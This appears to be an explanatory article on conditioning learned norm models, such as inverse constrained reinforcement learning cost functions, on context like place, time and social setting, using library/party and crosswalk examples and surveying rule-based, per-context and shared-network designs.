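# Conditioning learned norm models on location, time and social setting

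## Norms, cost functions and contexts

A learned norm model is a machine-learning model trained on records of people's behavior or on their stated judgments to estimate which acts they find acceptable. A robot, an automated vehicle or a software assistant can use it to check its plans. Conditioning the model on context means giving it information about the place, time or social occasion as an extra input, so that its estimate for the same act can vary with the context. For example, loud talk breaks a norm in a library but not at a party. In one city, drivers may be firmly expected to yield to a pedestrian waiting at the curb of a crosswalk without traffic signals, while in another the expectation may be much weaker.

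### What a norm is

A norm is a shared expectation about which acts people must, may or must not do in a given kind of situation. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) use a stricter working definition, in which an instruction to do or not do act A in context C is a norm if enough members of a community follow it and demand that others in the community follow it too. What people do is the descriptive side of the norm, and what they approve of and demand from each other is the injunctive side. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is only a widespread preference because nobody demands it of anyone. Lining up to order the coffee is a norm because people also expect it of each other. The definition does not require punishment, since a norm that everyone follows may never have needed any.

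Demand for a norm and compliance with it usually go together, but demand sometimes stays strong while compliance is already falling, and compliance can be high where demand is modest if people gain from complying. A machine's training data may be evidence of one and not the other. A model trained only on dashcam footage learns how often drivers in a city stop for pedestrians, which may be much less often than the city's people, including drivers, think they should.

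Norms also depend heavily on where people are. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms apply in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 percent of the norms they gave applied to only one scene. This work was preliminary, and the figure probably overstates how specific norms are, because someone shown a picture of a library will mention being quiet but won't think to mention the general rule against hitting people. Still, it suggests that much of what people regard as proper conduct is specific to a setting, meaning a kind of venue or occasion.

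### The parts of a norm

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), took commands, permissions and prohibitions apart into six components. Four of them matter most for a norm model:

- the character: whether the norm says must, may or must not
- the content: the act itself
- the condition of application: what has to hold for the norm to apply
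- the subject: the person or people it addresses

The remaining two are the authority who issues the norm, which unwritten social norms lack, and the occasion, which is usually a place or a span of time.

Von Wright's distinction between categorical and hypothetical norms matters for learning. An order to shut the window is categorical, because its only condition, that a window is open, can be inferred from the act. An order to shut the window if it starts raining is hypothetical, because it adds a condition that can't be inferred from the act. The ban on loud talk in a library also has such a condition, though von Wright might classify the library under "occasion" instead. Either way, a model can't infer from the act of talking loudly that the ban applies in libraries, so it has to get that information from another source.

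In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom drew on von Wright's logic to develop a syntax for writing down any rule or norm. Ostrom revised it in *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005). The syntax has five slots, and both running examples fit into them.

| Slot | Loud talk | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (who) | everyone present | drivers |
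| Deontic (must, may, must not) | must not | must |
| Aim (the act or outcome) | talk loudly | yield to the pedestrian |
| Conditions (when and where) | in a library | at a crosswalk without signals, when someone is waiting to cross |
| Or else (the assigned penalty) | none | a fine, where traffic law sets one |

A statement that fills the first four slots is a norm, and adding an "or else" makes it a rule. Yielding, for example, is a norm where people expect it only by custom, but a rule where the law attaches a fine.

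The useful distinction here is between attributes, which specify whom a norm addresses, and conditions, which specify when it applies. Ostrom mentions American states where people over twenty-one may buy alcohol, but only from Monday to Saturday, so age is an attribute and the day is a condition. When Saturday turns into Sunday, every customer in the shop loses the permission at once, whereas a customer's age stays with them wherever they go. This difference offers a fair test for classifying doubtful cases.

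The wording of a norm does not reliably show whether a fact is an attribute or a condition. "If you use the microwave, you must clean up your own mess" looks like a condition, but Ostrom notes that it could equally be read as addressing a group, the microwave users. The two are easier to confuse when the fact is a place, because Ostrom lists residence among the attributes, with age, sex and citizenship, while the place where an act happens is a condition. "People from this neighborhood must keep their voices down" and "people in this neighborhood must keep their voices down" are different norms that may be indistinguishable in a dataset of map coordinates. If the residents mostly share a race or a religion, the confusion can introduce a protected attribute (a characteristic on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment) into a model that received only locations.

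Later work on the grammar divides the conditions slot again, into activation conditions and execution constraints. Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, which describes software for coding such statements, uses the example of drivers who must stop in front of the stop line when the light is red. The red light is an activation condition, which determines whether the norm applies at all. "In front of the stop line" is an execution constraint, which qualifies how to carry out the act. Frantz and Siddiki's *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) explains that activation conditions hold before the act, but adds that a prepositional phrase can belong to either kind. The context inputs of a norm model serve as activation conditions. When a statement names no condition, Frantz has the coder read it as applying "under any condition", and a norm model without a context input in effect applies everything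 it learns in the same way.

### From a norm to a cost

A parsed norm still needs a weight. Ostrom supplies one by subtracting an amount, δ, from the material payoff, π, of a person who breaks the norm, so that the person's utility is u = π − δ. The amount stands for guilt, or for shame if others are watching. In her Snatch Game, one household puts goods out for trade and the other can grab them. A norm against snatching changes what the second household does only if δ exceeds the five units that snatching would bring. If δ is smaller, the household still feels the norm but behaves as it would without it.

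Machine learning has a close relative of δ in the cost function. Some definitions come first. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment: the car's speed, say, and the pedestrian's position. An act, a, is what the agent does next, such as braking. The reward r(s, a) measures how far the act advances the agent's own task, and the cost c(s, a) is a penalty attached to that act in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing acts in each state. A constraint is a limit on cost that the agent may not exceed, whatever reward it would gain. In their survey of the field, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set the agent the following problem, apart from a term that keeps its behavior slightly random:

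maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here E is an average over the ways events might unfold, t counts time steps, γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future, and ε is the limit. If costs are never negative, setting ε to zero gives a hard constraint. A larger ε gives a soft constraint, since the limit applies to an average and the agent can sometimes do something costly if it does so rarely.

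A constraint and a penalty can produce the same behavior in one place and different behavior in another. Liu and colleagues show this with a route-planning problem in which the short route runs through a spot that people avoid. The short route earns 10 and the detour earns 9, yet people take the detour. A learner can account for that by ruling the spot out or by attaching a penalty to it of, for instance, 1.5, which lowers the short route's value to 8.5. Both versions choose the detour. In a place where the detour earns only 8, the learner with the penalty takes the short route, while the learner with the constraint still takes the detour. Ostrom's δ behaves like the penalty, since a large enough temptation outweighs it. Which version is closer to human norms surely depends on the norm. Keeping quiet in a library is closer to the penalty version, because most people would shout if there were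 a fire.

### Inferring the cost from behavior

The costs of violating social norms aren't listed anywhere, and some norms are hard to write down. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the example of tailgating, which is hard to specify formally, though drivers can easily demonstrate how to avoid it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes the reward is already known and recovers a cost function from such demonstrations, which are recorded examples of human behavior. At the crosswalk, the algorithm might start with a cost of zero everywhere and a reward for arriving quickly. The best policy is then to drive straight past the waiting pedestrian, but the recorded drivers slow down and stop. The algorithm therefore raises the cost of driving on in that state, recomputes the best policy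 and compares it with the recordings, repeating these steps until the policy reproduces what the drivers did. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025), the resulting constraint forbids highly rewarding behavior that the demonstrator chose not to take.

The algorithm needs to know the reward because a driver who stops might be obeying a norm or might just enjoy a slow drive, and the recordings would fit both explanations. The known reward also helps with a difficulty that Malle and colleagues raise about learning by observation, which is that people who comply with a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. When people in a library refrain from shouting, for example, no event is recorded. If the algorithm has a measure of what people stood to gain from an act, the absence of that act becomes evidence of a norm against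 it. This probably works better on the road than in the library, because "arrive soon and safely" is a tolerable guess at what a driver wants, while no comparably simple guess covers a room full of readers.

Even with the right reward, demonstrations do not determine a unique cost function because, as Liu and colleagues stress, different constraints can explain the same behavior equally well. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behavior. The learned constraint may also differ from the one the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri and colleagues prove, for an idealized version of the method, that it covers every state from which failure is inevitable, not only the failure itself. At the crosswalk, that would include approaching too fast to stop. The speed that is too fast depends on the brakes, so a constraint learned from passenger cars does not transfer unchanged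 to a loaded truck.

### Adding the context

Conditioning changes the cost from c(s, a) to c(s, a, z), where z is the context variable: an observable fact, or several, about the place, time or social occasion. Each demonstration now comes with its z, the algorithm compares its policy with what people did in the same context, and the limit has to hold in each context:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ, z) ] ≤ ε for every z

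The cost of loud talk can then be high when z is "library" and close to zero when z is "party". Malle and colleagues, working from psychology, write a norm in a similar form, as a relation D(A, C) between an act and a context. D ranges from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), and related work puts an interval of uncertainty around that number.

It is useful to keep the context z separate from the state, though formally it could be included, because context changes slowly, is the same for everyone present, and mostly does not respond to what the agent does. A pedestrian steps off the curb in half a second, while the city stays the same for the whole trip. Some variables are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues describe a highway merge where the proper gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and good weather and grows when cars move fast on an open road in bad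 weather. The weather is clearly context and a car's speed is clearly state, but traffic density could be either. The choice matters for data collection because an hour of recording in one library contains thousands of states but only one context.

Context also differs from the attributes of the agent. Malle and colleagues count the agent's own role as part of context, along with the space, the time, the type of event and the roles of the other people there. Crawford and Ostrom's syntax treats a role as an attribute, which is safer. For example, Malle and colleagues point out that an algorithm that observes students and teachers without distinguishing them would infer that the teacher is violating norms. Setting z to "classroom" would not prevent this error, because the teacher and the students are in the same classroom.

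The demonstrator's type is harder to handle because nobody observes it. Ostrom emphasizes that people attach different strengths to the same norm in the same situation, so there is no single δ for everyone. For example, some drivers are impatient, and a model can only infer this from their driving. The city and the hour, however, can be given to the model before any driving is observed. If one city's recordings happen to contain more impatient drivers, a model that takes the city as z will attribute their impatience to the city's norm.

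How people get from a context to its norms is an open question. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) lists context-sensitive activation as one of four properties of the human norm system and explores two models of it. In one, a person notices enough features of the surroundings to conclude "this is a library", which activates the whole set of library norms. In the other, each feature, such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, activates its own norms. The person never needs to identify the place, because features that belong together tend to occur together. DARPA, the US defense research agency, funded a related project by Brown and Tufts researchers. DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017) illustrates the problem with a phone that rings in a quiet library. The phone's owner silences it, whispers, and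 goes outside to talk normally.

The two accounts suggest two forms of z for a norm model, a single label for the setting or a list of features. If a library hosts a party, a model with a single label has to treat the setting as either a library or a party and apply all the norms that come with it. With a list of features, the bookshelves activate a norm of quiet while the drinks table activates a norm of conversation, and the model needs a way to weigh them. Malle and colleagues do not choose between the accounts. They suggest that the two could work together, with the first few norms to become active narrowing down the kind of setting.

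## Why a norm model without context goes wrong

The case for giving a norm model the context z as an input rests on three premises:

1. The same act in the same local state can be acceptable in one context and unacceptable in another.
2. The demonstrations come from both contexts.
3. A cost function c(s, a) gives that act in that state a single value.

If all three points hold, the value is wrong for at least one context. The point about c(s, a) is true by definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute that norms vary or that the data is mixed.

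"Local state" here means what a robot's sensors register at one moment, such as how loudly someone is talking and how far away the nearest person is. Those readings can be identical in a library and at a party. A later section uses a survey of 90 societies to examine how far everyday norms vary. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* that methods for inferring constraints usually assume that every demonstrator obeys the same ones, although demonstrators may follow different or even conflicting constraints. Their example is the distance that trucks and cars should keep from other vehicles. Vehicle type is an attribute of the agent rather than the context, but mixing demonstrations that follow different constraints causes the same problem whether the constraints vary by agent or by context.

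### The library and the party

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a researcher records 100 visits to a library and 100 to a party, and notes whether each visitor talks loudly or quietly. In the library 2 people talk loudly, and at the party 90 do.

Turning these counts into costs takes a model of how people choose. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a common one, in which the probability of a course of action is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. If loud and quiet talk bring equal rewards, and loud talk also carries a cost c, this becomes a logit choice model:

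P(loud) = e^(−c) / (1 + e^(−c)), so c = ln((1 − p) / p)

Here p is the share of visitors who talk loudly.

| Data | Loud visits | p | Cost of loud talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 2 of 100 | 0.02 | 3.89 |
| Party | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | −2.20 |
| Pooled | 92 of 200 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The negative cost at the party means that people there avoid talking quietly. The pooled cost suits neither place, because an agent that follows it talks loudly on 46 percent of its visits to each, 23 times as often as the library's visitors and about half as often as the party's guests. If a robot gains one unit of reward by raising its voice, because people hear it sooner, the pooled cost of 0.16 will not stop it from doing so in the library, but the library's own cost of 3.89 would.

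The pooled cost also fits the data very poorly. With a separate cost for each place, the log-likelihood of the 200 visits is −42.3. With the pooled cost it is −138.0, barely better than the −138.6 from tossing a coin for each visitor. Recording more visits in the same proportions would not help, and changing the proportions would only shift the error between places. If the researcher records 1,000 library visits instead of 100 and people behave as before, 110 of the 1,100 visits are loud and the pooled cost rises to 2.20. The model then predicts that party guests will keep their voices down, even though nobody's norms have changed.

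Qiao and colleagues condition the cost on a variable z, but z is a hidden agent type that the algorithm infers by grouping demonstrations by behavior. With one choice per visit, this would group the 98 quiet library visitors with the 10 quiet party guests, and the 2 loud library visitors with the 90 loud party guests, so it would not recover the two settings. Longer recordings would probably separate the settings better. But a recording usually comes with a place and a time, so these don't have to be inferred.

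### How pooled hard constraints become permissive

A pooled cost can be wrong in either direction. When the model learns hard constraints, which forbid an act outright, pooling makes it too permissive. Scobee and Sastry begin with a model of the task that has no constraints. They then look for the constraint set C that rules out as much as possible of what a reward-seeking agent would probably have done, on the condition that C rules out nothing that a demonstrator did:

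maximize P(Ξ⁻(C)) subject to D ∩ Ξ⁻(C) = ∅

Ξ⁻(C) is the set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that C forbids, and D is the set of demonstrations. The condition is strict because a forbidden trajectory has probability zero under C, so a single violation in D makes the whole dataset impossible.

In the example, the 90 loud party guests keep the algorithm from learning any ban on loud talk, and one loud guest would have been enough. An act that appears anywhere in the data therefore counts as allowed everywhere. The algorithm can learn only bans that people obey in every context it has data from, so adding a new context can remove bans it could have learned but never add any. A company that extended its recordings from one city to twenty would end up with a more permissive model.

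Adding z fixes only part of the problem, because the 2 loud readers would still lead the model to drop the ban in the library. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations without violations and may otherwise learn a less restrictive set of constraints.

One of their experiments shows the value of keeping contexts apart. They first learned an ordinary walking reward from people crossing an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the same space. The algorithm correctly placed a constraint in the middle of the floor, but it also added three spurious ones. If they had pooled both sets of walks as demonstrations, a single walk straight across the empty floor would have eliminated the correct constraint.

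### Methods that tolerate violations

Several later methods relax the condition that no demonstrator may break the constraint. This helps with the two loud readers but does not solve the pooling problem.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the set of forbidden acts with a neural network that scores each act in each state from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). It still assumes that demonstrators obey the constraints. If quiet talk scores 1, the best-fitting score for loud talk in the pooled data is 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, so the network treats loud talk as nearly allowed in both places. The method favors few constraints, which pushes that score even closer to 1. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the original method to situations where chance affects the outcome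 and estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts, but it still learns hard constraints.

In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) learn penalties instead of bans, partly because people sometimes break rules for good reasons, as when they speed in an emergency. A few violations then lower the penalty without removing it. But a penalty learned this way from the pooled visits is the same 0.16.

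In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn soft constraints, which have to hold only on average. If that average is taken over pooled contexts and loud visits are limited to their observed share of 0.46, an agent can meet the limit by talking loudly on 92 of 100 library visits and never at a party. To exclude this, the limit has to hold separately for every context z.

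People can also supply information that the recordings lack. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) asks them to rank groups of demonstrations, so that the method can allow for violations of different severity. But people would presumably rank quiet library visits above loud ones and loud parties above quiet ones, and a model without z cannot fit both rankings.

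Methods from 2026 still use the permissive condition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for demonstrators with different aims. It sorts them into groups, learns what each group prefers, and looks for hard constraints that all groups share. Only states that no demonstrator visited can become constraints. In a test on a grid, some demonstrators liked grass, others liked rocks, and none could enter water. Over 50 runs, the method found about 95 percent of the forbidden squares on average, and about 87 percent of the squares it marked were forbidden. This is a sensible way to separate preferences from obstacles, but it would treat loud party guests as people who like loud talk, and so would not forbid loud talk to anyone. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual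 Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) also assumes that demonstrators obey the constraints, and it penalizes any learned constraint that a demonstration breaks.

These methods can also be too strict. Shah and colleagues found that their method marked ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had happened to cross them, and Yang and Sibai warn of the same error in their own approach. Data from more places would reduce this error, but unless the model can tell the places apart, it would also make the model more likely to permit behavior that is forbidden in some of them.

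### Richer states

One objection to a separate context label is that context can be part of the state. If s includes the bookshelves, the dance floor and the clock, then c(s, a) can already differ between the library and the party. This objection holds where sensors register everything that determines the norm. In the highway merge that Liu and colleagues describe, for example, a model that receives the speed, the traffic density and the weather needs no such label.

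Other norms depend on facts the sensors don't detect. The same hall can host a concert one day and a memorial service the next, and a crosswalk may look much the same in two cities whose drivers behave differently.

A rich state also doesn't help if the model cannot express the right constraint. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm chooses among bans on a single state, a single action or a single feature. It could ban loud talk or being in the library, but both bans together would forbid loud talk everywhere and keep everyone out of the library. To ban only loud talk in the library, someone must first define a feature for that combination, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. A neural network can learn such combinations by itself, so the objection is strongest for a flexible model with rich sensors and data from many contexts. Even then, developers need to record z to know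 how many libraries their data cover and to test the model in each kind of setting.

### General principles

Perhaps the real norm is the same everywhere and only its application varies. "Do not disturb others" holds in a library and at a party, and loud talk breaks the norm only where it disturbs someone. On this view, a model should learn one general cost function from all the data.

Some constraints do apply regardless of the task. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Pooling demonstrations from different tasks helps here because each task provides evidence about the same constraint.

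For loud talk, however, the objection only moves the context to another part of the formula. The cost could be δ · d(s, a, z), where d is the number of people disturbed and δ is the cost per person. The weight δ may well be the same everywhere, but a microphone measures loudness, not disturbance. Speech at the same volume might disturb thirty readers but no dancers, so the model still needs z to calculate d.

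Principles are also hard to recover from behavior. The proof by Qadri and colleagues implies that safe driving alone cannot distinguish a rule against crashing from a rule against every state that makes a crash inevitable. The behavior of quiet readers likewise fits both "do not disturb others" and "never talk loudly", but only the first carries over correctly to a party.

Some principles do not specify which act to take. To show respect, a man traditionally takes his hat off in a church but covers his head in a synagogue, and the aim of avoiding collisions does not determine which side of the road to drive on. The objection therefore holds for harms that are the same everywhere and that sensors can detect, such as broken plates, but not for conventions.

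### Bad local habits

A model that learns how people behave in a particular place also learns their bad habits. Gaurav and colleagues, for example, adjust the constraint until the agent behaves like the demonstrators, so the constraint comes to permit any bad habits in the recordings. The section on automated vehicles covers experts' warnings about unsafe local driving habits.

Pooling data spreads such habits instead of correcting them. Suppose drivers yield to 90 percent of waiting pedestrians in one city and 30 percent in another. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both would yield to about 60 percent everywhere, which would be an improvement in the second city but dangerous in the first. It would also hide the difference between the cities. A conditioned model would assign a visibly low penalty to failing to yield in the second city, and someone could then ask whether that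 is acceptable. Glazier and colleagues similarly suggest using models of human trade-offs to draw people's attention to decisions they could improve.

The objection holds where a habit endangers people. In such cases, local recordings should not decide the norm, and designers can set a fixed limit that applies for every z and let the learned cost vary only within it. The objection is much weaker for etiquette, because local expectations are most of what makes loud talk rude.

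### Uniform behavior

A model that behaves the same everywhere is easier to predict and audit. Pedestrians who have met one car that uses it know what to expect from the next, and an auditor has only one cost function to test. With ten yes-or-no context variables, there would be 1,024 combinations, and an auditor could hardly examine them all closely.

But people in a library predict a newcomer's behavior from the library's norms, and a robot that talks as loudly there as it does at parties will surprise them. An auditor can easily inspect the pooled cost of 0.16 but has nothing to compare it with, because it is not the norm of any actual place. The objection supports a rule that someone has chosen, such as always stopping for a waiting pedestrian, but not an average that depends on where the researcher happened to record.

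A chosen rule is the better option when a mistake could injure someone and excessive caution does little harm. It is also reasonable when contexts differ too little to justify the extra testing. It works badly where the strict behavior itself violates a norm, such as driving very slowly on a fast road.

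## How a norm model takes context as input

A model can use z in its cost function in different ways. It can learn a separate set of norms for every context, but then nothing it learns in a library helps it in a reading room. It can also share nearly all its parameters across contexts and let z adjust only a few. With more sharing, the model needs fewer demonstrations per context, but it relies on stronger assumptions about how norms vary, which may be wrong.

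Models that learn a cost from demonstrations can all use the same objective. Liu and colleagues write inverse constrained reinforcement learning as three nested optimization problems. With z added, and without the term that keeps behavior slightly random, their objective becomes:

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of
Σ_z p(z) { E_people[ r(s, a) − λ_z c(s, a, z) ] − E_agent[ r(s, a) − λ_z c(s, a, z) ] − λ_z ε }

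Here p(z) is the share of the data that comes from context z, E_people averages over the demonstrations recorded there, and E_agent averages over what the policy π does there. The innermost step finds the policy with the highest reward after subtracting its costs, weighted by λ_z. The middle step raises λ_z for as long as the agent's cost in context z exceeds the people's by more than ε. The outermost step then raises the cost of an act in context z if the agent chooses it there and people don't. Each context has its own λ_z because the limit has to hold in each one separately.

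Most of the designs below are different forms of the cost function c(s, a, z). The exception is a list of rules, which a robot can learn from people's judgments without a cost function.

### Rules with belief intervals

In the rule-based design, each norm includes the context in which it applies. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017) attach an interval [α, β] to each statement that an act is obligatory, forbidden or permissible in a context. In their example, the ban on yelling in a library has strong support, with an interval of [0.9, 1], while the ban on talking there has weak and mixed support, with an interval of [0.3, 0.6].

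The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning under uncertainty that distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. An agent distributes a total mass of 1 over the possible answers, and it may assign some of that mass to a set of answers without dividing it among them. Suppose a robot is judging whether people may talk in a library. It places 0.3 on "yes", 0.5 on "no" and the remaining 0.2 on "yes or no", because it has too little evidence to divide that part between the two.

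- The belief in "yes" is the mass that supports it outright, 0.3.
- The plausibility of "yes" is 1 minus the belief in "no", or 0.5.

The interval is therefore [0.3, 0.5]. A robot that has never seen a library has the interval [0, 1], while one that has watched a thousand people split evenly has an interval close to [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability would be 0.5 for both robots.

Each new observation d moves both ends of the interval:

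new belief = p₁ · (old belief) + p₂ · (belief given d), with p₁ + p₂ = 1

The same formula applies to plausibility. A plain yes counts as [1, 1] and a plain no as [0, 0]. With p₂ = 0.2, a robot that starts at [0, 1] moves to [0.2, 1] after a yes, then to [0.16, 0.8] after a no. Each answer narrows the interval by a fifth, so the width measures how much evidence the robot has. Whether people answered yes or no affects only the interval's position.

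Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on a survey in which 360 people judged whether various acts fit pictured scenes. Two simulated agents walked from a library into a boardroom and learned whether people may talk, read or walk in each. One agent always knew where it was, while the other became unsure near the boardroom door. In the survey, 42 percent of people said talking was allowed in the library. The first agent estimated an interval of [0.27, 0.64], which contains that figure. The second agent's interval, [0.57, 0.78], was too high because it had counted some talking in the boardroom, where everyone accepts it, as evidence about the library. Its interval was also narrower, since it had used the same observations for both places. An agent that misjudges where it is can become both wrong and more confident. Every design that takes z as given has this problem, but a list of rules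 has nothing else to correct the mistake.

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) put this kind of rule on Pepper, a humanoid robot. An experimenter drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place Pepper filmed its surroundings, and a neural network trained on pictures of places converted the images into feature vectors. Pepper compared these vectors with the clusters it had stored for each kind of place it knew. If none was close enough, it treated the place as a new kind. The experimenter then supplied the correct name, whether Pepper had matched the place to a known kind or not. Pepper was right at four of the five places of a new kind and at four of the five of a known kind.

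Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to perform one of six acts, such as talking loudly or walking around. The experimenter typed answers based on the results of earlier norm studies. Pepper learned that it may talk loudly in a kitchen but not in any of the other four kinds of place.

The recognition half of this test is more convincing than the norm half. Pepper set a new norm's interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1] after one answer, which gives up the main advantage of Dempster-Shafer theory. It could ask at most 30 questions, and it filled in 24 combinations of act and place. Six of those have mixed intervals and needed two answers each, so the other 18 must each rest on a single answer. This means that every time Pepper repeated a question at a second place of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. For instance, the experimenter told it not to talk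 quietly in one library but allowed it in the other, and the interval moved from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Starting each norm at [0, 1] would have been safer. Ayub and Wagner left making the robot act on what it had learned to future work.

A rule can start out general and gain conditions, such as location, later. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) gave a robot rules such as "forbid trashing an object if anyone owns it", whose conditions can include the area an object is in. When a person forbids an act, the robot starts with a rule that has no conditions, then adds conditions that stop the rule from forbidding things people have allowed. A rule learned in one room therefore applies in every room until a counterexample appears. This saves a lot of teaching, but the robot can only use conditions that its designers put in its vocabulary,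 and its early rules may be far too broad.

### A separate cost for each context

A model can also learn one cost function per context:

c(s, a, z) = c_z(s, a)

The objective then splits into independent problems, one for each z. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose a design of this kind that arranges norms in a cube, with contexts along one side and acts along another. Each cell holds a number between −1 (strongly prohibited) and +1 (strongly prescribed). Each slice contains the norms for one context, and the robot plans within that slice using a separate decision process. Their running example is a robot nursing assistant that starts with about a dozen contexts, such as a hallway or a patient's room. The full design was untested when they described it.

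If a norm model learns a separate cost for each context, training it on recordings from a party cannot remove a ban it learned from recordings in a library. Developers can also add or correct a context without retraining the rest.

The drawback is the amount of data this approach requires. In the invented library, 2 percent of visitors talk loudly. If a researcher records only ten visits, there is an 82 percent chance that nobody talks loudly in any of them. The estimated cost is then infinite, so the model treats talking loudly as absolutely banned. Even with 100 visits, the standard error of the cost is about 0.7, on a true value of 3.89. Partial pooling, which a later section explains, reduces this error by using data from other contexts.

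The number of contexts also grows when location is combined with who is present. The nursing assistant may need different norms for a patient's room when the patient is alone, when a doctor is present and when a visitor is present. Most norms would be the same in all three, but a model with separate costs for each context has to learn them three times.

How wasteful this is depends on how much norms overlap between scenes. The lists that people write for each scene probably understate that overlap. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues showed people a scene and asked about acts that others had listed as permitted in different scenes. People accepted 66 percent of these acts.

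Prohibitions seem to overlap across scenes more than prescriptions do. Malle, Rosen and colleagues found that 46 percent of the most frequently listed prohibitions belonged to a single scene, compared with 87.5 percent of the prescriptions. Since a learned cost mainly represents what people avoid, sharing across scenes probably helps a norm model more than one would expect from the prescriptions alone.

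### One network for all contexts

The most obvious way to share is to train one neural network on all the data and give it z along with the state and the act:

c(s, a, z) = f(s, a, z)

Engineers call this concatenation because they append z to the network's other inputs. It works only if the network can make the effect of z depend on the act. Suppose the model is linear, so that the cost is w · φ(s, a) + v · z, where φ is a list of features such as loudness. In the library, the term v · z then adds the same amount to the cost of loud and quiet talk, so the agent chooses between them exactly as it does at a party. A network with hidden layers avoids this problem if the data contains enough contexts for it to learn how z changes the cost of each act.

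A network trained on few contexts tends to fit the particular values of z it has seen. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) notes this tendency in deep reinforcement learning policies and addresses the hard case of a single training context. Its theory requires contexts that vary continuously, so that anything between two contexts is also a context. This assumption is reasonable for the weight of a load or the friction of a road, but there is no obvious halfway point between a library and a funeral. A bare label for a new setting also gives the network nothing to extrapolate from.

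A more structured version shares the features and lets the context set their weights:

c(s, a, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ(e(z)) φᵢ(s, a)

Here e(z) is an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents the context, ideally with similar contexts close together. The embedding can come from text. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) describes a robot controller that compresses a language embedding of each task, then uses a learned map to turn it into a vector that selects the features that matter. All tasks share the other cost parameters. Once the cost of a task is known, the method can also learn constraints from the demonstrations. This is similar to a cost that takes an observed z, though the context is an instruction to a robot rather than a social setting. With a text embedding, a model can relate a new setting to known ones before anyone has recorded behavior there. This typically fails when two settings have similar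 descriptions but opposite norms, as a church and a synagogue can.

A mixture of experts combines several complete cost functions, the experts, and uses the context to decide how much each one counts:

c(s, a, z) = Σₖ gₖ(z) cₖ(s, a)

One expert might represent quiet places and another festive ones. *MoS-VLA* (2025) applies a similar formula to policies. It writes the policy for each context as a weighted sum of learned basis functions and finds the weights from one demonstration, without further training of the networks, so a new context requires only a few new weights. But a blend can be worse than any of its parts. An equal mixture of "keep left" and "keep right" steers down the middle of the road if the model mixes policies, and is indifferent between the two sides if it mixes costs. The geography-conditioned driving model AnyD, which the section on automated vehicles covers, also trains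 one network for many places.

### Contextual inverse reinforcement learning

The map from contexts to weights can be simple enough to analyze mathematically. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, learn a reward of the form

R(s, z) = zᵀ W φ(s)

where W is a table with one row for each component of the context and one column for each feature of the state. Their motivating case is medicine. A patient's heart rate and blood pressure are the state, while age and other facts that stay fixed during treatment are the context, which determines what counts as a healthy reading.

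The algorithm minimizes the loss

Loss(W) = E_z[ zᵀ W (μ_agent(z) − μ_people(z)) ]

in which μ lists the discounted total of each feature over a course of behavior. The agent's policy is the best one for the current W, so by that standard it does at least as well as the people, and the loss is never negative. The loss is zero when the people's behavior is optimal in every context under the learned reward. A table of zeros would also achieve this, because every act would then be equally good, so one version of the algorithm rescales W to a fixed length after each step.

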